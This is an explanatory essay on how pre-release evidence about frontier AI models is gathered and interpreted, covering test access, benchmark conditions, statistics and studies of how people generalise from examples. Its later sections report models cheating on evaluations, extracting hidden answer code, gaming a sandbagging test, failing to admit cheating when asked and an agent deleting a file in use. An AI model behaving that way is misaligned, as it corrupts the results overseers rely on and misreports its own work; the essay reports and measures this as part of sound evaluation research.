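# How experts judge an AI model's abilities before its release

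## What is known about a model before its release, and who knows it

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build such models, and their employees work with each new one for weeks or months before the public can. Meanwhile, outsiders have to base their opinions of the model on pre-release signals, which are any evidence of its abilities that comes out before the public can use it, such as a test score, a demonstration, a leak or an account from somebody who has tried it. Governments and investors act on those opinions, so it matters how good they are, which depends first on who has seen which evidence.

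### From the training run to the public

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts as it trains the model. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint someone tests before release may differ from the one customers get. Developers also keep several variants of a model at the same time. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Two people who both used a model before its release may therefore have used different versions.

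OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model runs in an isolated environment without internet access during research, and only researchers work with it. They can also give it far more computing power than a customer would buy. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents, copies of a model that act through software tools, working as a team on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

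After a safety review, employees begin to use the model in their ordinary work, which gives it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI added checks before this stage for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then went through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

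Staff learn things at this stage that tests did not reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. Those failures were in the model's conduct, but tests can miss abilities in the same way.

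Invited outside testers usually get less access than the developer's own staff. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and gave external testers different iterations of the model, some with training against harmful answers and some without. How long such testers have is often kept secret. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the result. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can carry out alone, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have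 taken too long to develop. The longest documented period for a recent model was for GPT-5, when METR received a checkpoint four weeks before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot from November 2026 in which METR, Apollo and two other research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Both efforts are meant to assess risk, and the public learns about the models' abilities mostly as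 a by-product.

Companies tend to release models in stages. OpenAI first opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Anyone may use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted users get the more permissive Mythos 5.1. Access can also be withdrawn after release. Access to the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ended on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, though Anthropic was working to restore it, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

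### How word gets out

The developer's announcement is the most prominent source of information about a new model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The system card has more detail, and the developer can correct it after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's results on a medical test 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test wrongly.

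Government institutes publish their own findings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, then performed well above that trend. A result clearly above the trend of earlier models is a capability leap, but it is often hard to tell at the time whether a result is a leap or only the start of a steeper trend, and AISI left that question open.

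Private evaluators do similar work. When OpenAI announced Astra, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison reported the score on his blog and promised to write more once he had access to the model. Readers that week could also learn that Astra had nearly perfect scores on three very hard tests. These results can both be true because the index combines other tests.

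People's impressions are another source of information. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, called Fable 5 "the biggest step up I've felt in our models since Opus 4.5", a remark quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers with early access also share their views, though often through the developer. Anthropic printed their comments in its announcement of Fable 5 and described them as a selection. Testimonials are a very clear example of a selection effect, the distortion that arises when only some results, usually the best, become public.

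Leaks are rarer and vaguer. In November 2023 Reuters reported that researchers had warned OpenAI's board about an unannounced project called Q*, whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Some models also appear in public under a false name. In spring 2024 OpenAI entered GPT-4o as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The voters had no stake in the result, which gives their votes some value as evidence, but OpenAI chose which version to enter.

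### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One benchmark, FrontierMath Tier 4, has 50 problems that take most human mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Astra's score of 98% therefore means it missed one problem.

Such a number depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. One choice is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Another is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model can write a program on its own, but it needs a scaffold to run the program, read the error message and try again. Allowing more tokens and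 building a better scaffold are two ways to do elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

AISI acknowledges that its hacking tests understate what models can do, since it allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It keeps the cap because recent models would otherwise succeed so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they can handle. In its longer exercises, which simulate attacks on whole computer networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

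How much a small token limit lowers a model's score depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from three generations, which were given far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the average score by 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, but the test used only 12 problems and the margin of error was nearly as large as the gain. The extra tokens added about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of the two software benchmarks. A low score under a small token limit may therefore reflect either the limit or the model's lack of ability.

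Generous elicitation can also overstate how well a model will perform for its users. In one condition of the same study, the model could submit repeated answers and was told each time whether it was right. This roughly doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the last. Users who ask a question because they don't know the answer can't give the model this feedback.

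Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also inflate a model's score. If the training data included a web page with twenty of a benchmark's problems and their solutions, the model may have memorized those twenty, and its score would then overstate how well it does on new problems.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. ExploitBench is already saturated, because Astra scored 100% and no later model can beat that. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because they were saturated. Saturation also makes it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous. If nearly every strong model passes a test, a pass is poor evidence that a particular model is dangerous and no evidence that it is safe. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos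 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

### Possible, reliable, available

After reading a headline that a new model can break into a company's network, one might want to know whether the model can ever do this, whether it does it reliably, and whether the released product will do it at a normal price. Reactions to new models often treat these three questions as one, but their answers can differ completely.

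No model had completed AISI's simulated attack "Cooling Tower" until AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The model can therefore complete the attack, but not reliably. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 97% when *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 10. A model with this success rate is useful to an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed, but not to an employer who needs the job done properly the first time.

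McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model's reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach, and a model is more efficient if its solutions take fewer tokens. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis, greater reliability on five and greater efficiency on four.

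The price of using a model is easy to underrate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, an attempt with AISI's larger budget of 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000 before any discounts, compared with $20 to $100 for the smaller budget. Most subscribers would notice that difference far more than a state's hackers would.

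Paying customers may not get the advertised model either. Fable 5 could pass a request to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the substitution rate was 100%, so Mythos 5's scores did not show how Fable 5 would perform there for a customer, although the two products share the same weights.

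### What people decide on such evidence

Release decisions depend mostly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes from the company's tests that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. Such a rule works only if the tests bring out what the model can do, which is why METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among companies' stated intentions. Sometimes the evidence delays a release. The website Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

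Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, watches the numbers rise and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are right. But the objection is a good one, because a higher score cannot settle whether the model has crossed the threshold unless someone has said in advance which score would count.

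Legislators now require some of this work. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its risk assessments meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. People preparing defences have to look further ahead than a regulator judging one product. AISI tracks hacking ability to help the government prepare, and warns that abilities now under controlled access may spread. An expensive success in 3 of 10 attempts is therefore already a useful warning, even if hardly anyone is allowed to use the model.

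Buyers, by contrast, have little use for a feat that a model manages only once and at great expense. Someone choosing a coding tool has more use for another Artificial Analysis figure that Willison quoted, which showed that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on the firm's index of coding agents at less than half the cost per task. Investors want the same information, ideally some months before anyone can measure it.

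## What a test score or a demonstration can show in principle

A score depends on both the model and the test conditions. Changing the inference compute, scaffold, prompt or task set can change the score even if the weights stay the same. Chance and the developer's choice of which results to publish also affect it. Some of these influences make a model look better than it is, and others make it look worse. Several of them can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

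### The conditions of the test

McFadyen and colleagues designed their June 2026 study at AISI to isolate the effect of inference compute. They gave three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models the same scaffold and up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. An attempt could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and include up to 999 submitted answers. Including earlier data on two sets of hacking tasks, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

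The researchers also tried two ways of using the same number of tokens. A model could use them all in one long attempt, or split them among ten shorter attempts and get credit if any succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit (upper end) | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | Solved, one long attempt | Solved, ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 42% | 61% |
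| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 63% | 65% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50% | 78% |

Scores on HealthBench hardly rose with longer attempts, but they rose a great deal when the models could start again. A tester who had tried only longer attempts would have concluded that extra compute was useless on that benchmark. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The two oldest models also stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. A tester who cuts every model off early will therefore tend to underrate the newest one most, and may miss a real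 leap in ability.

Developers often let customers choose how much compute a model uses. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published results for GPT-5.4 at two such settings. At the higher setting, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 7.8 points relative to the score predicted from its coding score.

The scaffold determines whether a model can use a large token budget. Some models in the AISI study could process only 200,000 tokens at once, but they could work through 10 million because the scaffold had them replace their older notes with a summary whenever the text grew too long.

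A test score also depends on the prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same hacking tasks with different instructions, and the strictest warning against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Such a warning can lower the score, because a tester may count a cheated run as a pass.

The choice of tasks can favour one company over another. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's general level from many benchmarks and then looked for scores that differed from what that level predicted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

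### Sixteen tries at a task

A model that solves a task in 10% of tries has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of solving it at least once in 16 tries. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

That calculation assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. A benchmark average of 10% could also come from a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case 16 tries would still give 10%. So 81% is the most that 16 independent tries could yield on a benchmark with a one-try average of 10%. The one-try and 16-try figures are much more informative together than either is alone, because a large difference between them means that the model can solve many of the tasks, but not reliably.

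The higher figure matters to users only if they can recognise the successful try. A programmer can check by running the code, but someone with a medical question usually has no way to check the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback from McFadyen and colleagues, and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller figure is inflated, because it counts right answers that the model later replaced with wrong ones.

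### Sampling error and the best of many variants

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical distance between this score and the score on the whole pool, is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

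A score of 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the score is consistent with a true success rate between about 40% and 60%. When two models each score near 50% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the gap between them must be about 14 points to exceed the 95% margin for the difference. If both models take the same 100 tasks and tend to fail the same ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, a gap of 10 points is enough.

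Very high scores also leave a model's true success rate uncertain. GPT-6 Astra missed one of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%.

The formula for standard error gives too small a value when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large.

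Large benchmarks also produce close rankings that mean little. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance, including the 0.8 points that separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4o. A more sensitive test might have ruled out chance for some of these gaps, but it would have required results for individual questions, which were not public.

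Sampling error averages out if developers publish every score, but not if a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, because good luck probably raised that score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If ten variants would all score 50% in the long run and each is tested on its own random set of 100 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. The effect is smaller if all ten are tested on the same tasks, because they share any luck in the choice of tasks.

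*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before the release of Llama 4. The study's data covered 243 models and 2 million of the site's contests between pairs of models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there.

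To see how much a second entry could help, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. That is correct, but a developer who may pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. The dispute is about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain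 of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. On the site's scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of contests.

LMArena has the stronger argument about pure luck. But if the variants really differ, the best one will keep its advantage as new votes arrive, though perhaps only with these voters. In another of the paper's experiments, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a fixed test with similar prompts, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model had judged that test. Willison complained instead that the unpublished scores would have shown how well each company was really doing. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten models at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

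### Saturated tests and common scales

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains why a saturated benchmark cannot tell good models apart. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Take *a* = 1 and two models with abilities of 4 and 5. On items of difficulty 0 they score 98.2% and 99.3%. On items of difficulty 4.5, they score 38% and 62%. The models are equally far apart in both cases, but a tester would need more than 700 of the easy items for the gap to exceed the usual margin of error, and only about 30 of the hard ones.

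By spring 2026, the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified barely separated the best coding models. The top five in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of each other on it, while their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points. Very hard tests likewise fail to separate weak models. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better.

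A test's designer can choose the levels of ability at which it best tells models apart. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the items are about equally hard, the test separates models well when their ability is near that difficulty and poorly otherwise. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer items at each level, which makes the results noisier.

A benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise with ability, affects how large an advance looks. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The same improvement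 could therefore be reported as a breakthrough or as steady progress, depending on the benchmark.

To build such an index, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Epoch's index grew out of a method by Ho and colleagues, who used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The abilities they estimated predicted METR's separate measurements of how long a task each model can handle, accounting for 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Anthropic has adapted the method for internal use.

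An index of this kind assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which its inventors admit is untrue. It works in practice because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low on the index despite being excellent in its own field. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers using statistical models that assume a single ability need to check carefully that one ability does explain the answers. They need results on individual items to do this, but developers seldom publish them in a consistent form.

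Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that existing scales lack equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same amount of warming. A rise from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the formula to match, and predict every benchmark score just as well. The models would stay in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them would change. A claim that a model is a leap therefore needs to name the scale on which the model departs from the trend, and is more convincing if it holds on several scales.

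### A success chosen from many attempts

An informal demonstration is a display of a model's ability without a fixed task set, a scoring rule or a record of failed attempts. Suppose a developer shows a video of a model repairing a large program, and a viewer wants to know whether the model succeeds at such jobs 50% of the time or 10%. The viewer can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds that the rate is 50% rather than 10% by the ratio of the video's probability under the first rate to its probability under the second.

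If the developer made one attempt and would have shown the result either way, a success is five times as likely at a 50% success rate as at a 10% rate (0.5/0.1). A viewer who started at even odds should now be 83% confident in the higher rate. If the developer instead made 20 attempts and chose a success to show, the video could be identical, but the viewer learns only that at least one of the 20 worked. The probability of that is almost 1 at the higher rate and 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.88, at the lower one. The ratio is about 1.14 to 1, which raises the viewer's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 53%.

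Viewers of a demonstration rarely know how many attempts were made. A viewer who thinks one attempt and 20 attempts equally likely should treat a successful demonstration as favouring a 50% success rate over a 10% rate by only about 1.5 to 1, which is much closer to the ratio for 20 attempts than to the ratio for one. A full count of attempts and successes would settle which rate is more likely. For example, ten successes in 20 attempts would favour the 50% rate by about 27,000 to 1.

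Selected demonstrations still provide some evidence of ability. A model with a 0.1% success rate cannot, for most purposes, do the task. At least one success in 20 attempts is about 44 times as likely if the rate is 10% than if it is 0.1%. If the success is genuine, the video is therefore strong evidence that the model can sometimes do the task, but almost no evidence of how reliably it does so.

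The same arithmetic applies when a sceptic posts a screenshot of a model's mistake. A single unselected failure favours a 50% success rate over a 90% rate by 5 to 1. A failure chosen from 20 attempts favours it by only 1.14 to 1, because even a model with a 90% success rate will probably fail at least once in 20 attempts.

### Scores that are too low

A low score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better elicitation might have turned a failure into a success. The AISI study shows how to recognise the problem by plotting the score against the number of tokens used and checking whether the curve is still rising at the end. On one set of 71 hacking tasks, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call even the results under their generous limits a conservative lower bound, because they used a single simple scaffold.

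No corresponding procedure can find an upper bound. If scores stop improving, the model may have reached its limit, or it may need a different scaffold, and nobody can try every scaffold. A poor result is therefore harder to interpret for safety testers, who want to know the most harm a model could do, than for a buyer. If the buyer's own setup resembles the test, the poor result shows what the buyer can expect.

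A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It could hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or try to work out what the testers want and supply it. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Forkast, the same model tried to game an Apollo Research test for sandbagging, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose. A model that misjudges what a test measures could make its score too high or too low, so testers cannot correct for this by adding a few points.

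### Cheating

Models also cheat on tests, which can make their scores far too high. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

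METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
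| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding them removes data from several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

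In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked attempted to cheat on hacking tests, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to do so more. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done. AISI has people read the records of its tests before it publishes a result, and it knows of no published score inflated by undetected cheating.

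Kouremetis measured how much difference such checks make. Across 22 models and 23 hacking tasks, the average pass rate under the ordinary prompt was 41.5%. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered it to 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. The strictest prompt reduced cheating overall, but four models cheated more under it.

By late 2026, models differed widely in how often they cheated. The security company Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, of the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than METR does. In one case, an agent asked to free up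 disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates therefore cannot be used to correct benchmark scores, but they do indicate which models' successes most need checking.

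## Experiments on how people judge AI from a few examples

Bayes' rule gives the amount a viewer should learn from one success. To find out what people actually conclude, several research groups have shown volunteers some of a model's answers and asked how it would do on other questions. The volunteers made some mistakes that knowing the total number of attempts would not have prevented, because they misjudged which tasks are similar for a model.

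### From one question to another

Someone who sees a model answer college physics questions will probably trust it with elementary maths but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. The function, written *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′.

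This function matters because users choose which questions to give a model. On a benchmark, where the questions are fixed, a model that can do everything its rival can do will never score lower. But it can do worse in use if its users trust it with questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first.

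Suppose a user has 100 mathematics questions, of which 60 are on arithmetic, 20 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. After trying Model A, the user sees that it can only do arithmetic and gives it only the arithmetic questions. It gets all 60 right. Model B solves a few multivariable problems, so the user decides that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $5, Model A earns the user $60 and Model B loses $20. Model B is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs less than $1.

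Vafa and colleagues prove that some pattern of use would produce such a reversal for any pair of models in which one can do everything the other can, unless either model gets everything right or everything wrong. To learn how people actually generalize, which the proof does not address, they ran a survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in each new round. In the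 resulting 18,972 examples, people change their minds much more often than they would in ordinary use.

People generalized in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model's answer was right. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

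Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with what eight real models could do. Their measure gives more weight to wrong answers the surer a user needs to be before trusting a model. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who accepts a 50% chance of a right answer, but worst, at 0.379, for a user who requires 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored 0.392 at the 99% level. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because a short interaction makes people overconfident.

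The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong, and getting fewer questions wrong earns a model almost no credit. Calculated from the scores, that confidence was a little over 60% for both models, and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. GPT-4 still came first at the 90% setting. No participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name.

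The individual failures are more persuasive. Meta's largest Llama 2 model correctly answered an economics question about consumer spending but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of football players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical problem. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

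Overconfidence can also do harm by making people check less. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. As the AI improves, the worker sensibly spends less effort on each project and takes on more of them. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort per project too much, and over some range of model sizes a bigger model then lowers total output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still grows with model size, but more slowly. This result is mathematical and involved no participants, but it shows that overrating and underrating an AI can do different amounts of harm.

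### Hard for people, hard for a model?

One reason people generalize badly is that they expect a model to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit performance anthropomorphism, or human projection. In their theory, people judge how difficult a task is for an AI by taking a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI.

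The weight λ ranges from 0, for someone who knows exactly what is difficult for the AI, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on what is difficult for people.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They gave the questions to adults recruited online and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. They also gave the questions to ChatGPT in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and failed about as often on questions that people found easy as on those they found hard. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results (R² = 0.002).

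Next, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on some of these questions, and 222 others predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups earned small bonuses for accuracy. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest questions, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right.

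Human difficulty explained 39% of the variation in beliefs about people and 12.5% of the variation in beliefs about ChatGPT. These shares are hard to compare with the 0.2% for ChatGPT's results, because a single right or wrong answer is noisier than a stated probability. The slopes are easier to compare. When a question was 10 points harder for humans, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of a correct answer by nearly 7 points for a person and about 3 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 1 point, which could have been chance. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty less for ChatGPT than for people, but still much more than ChatGPT's results justified.

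In the last part of the experiment, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one question and then revised their estimate for another. A success raised their estimates more if the question was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if the question was easy.

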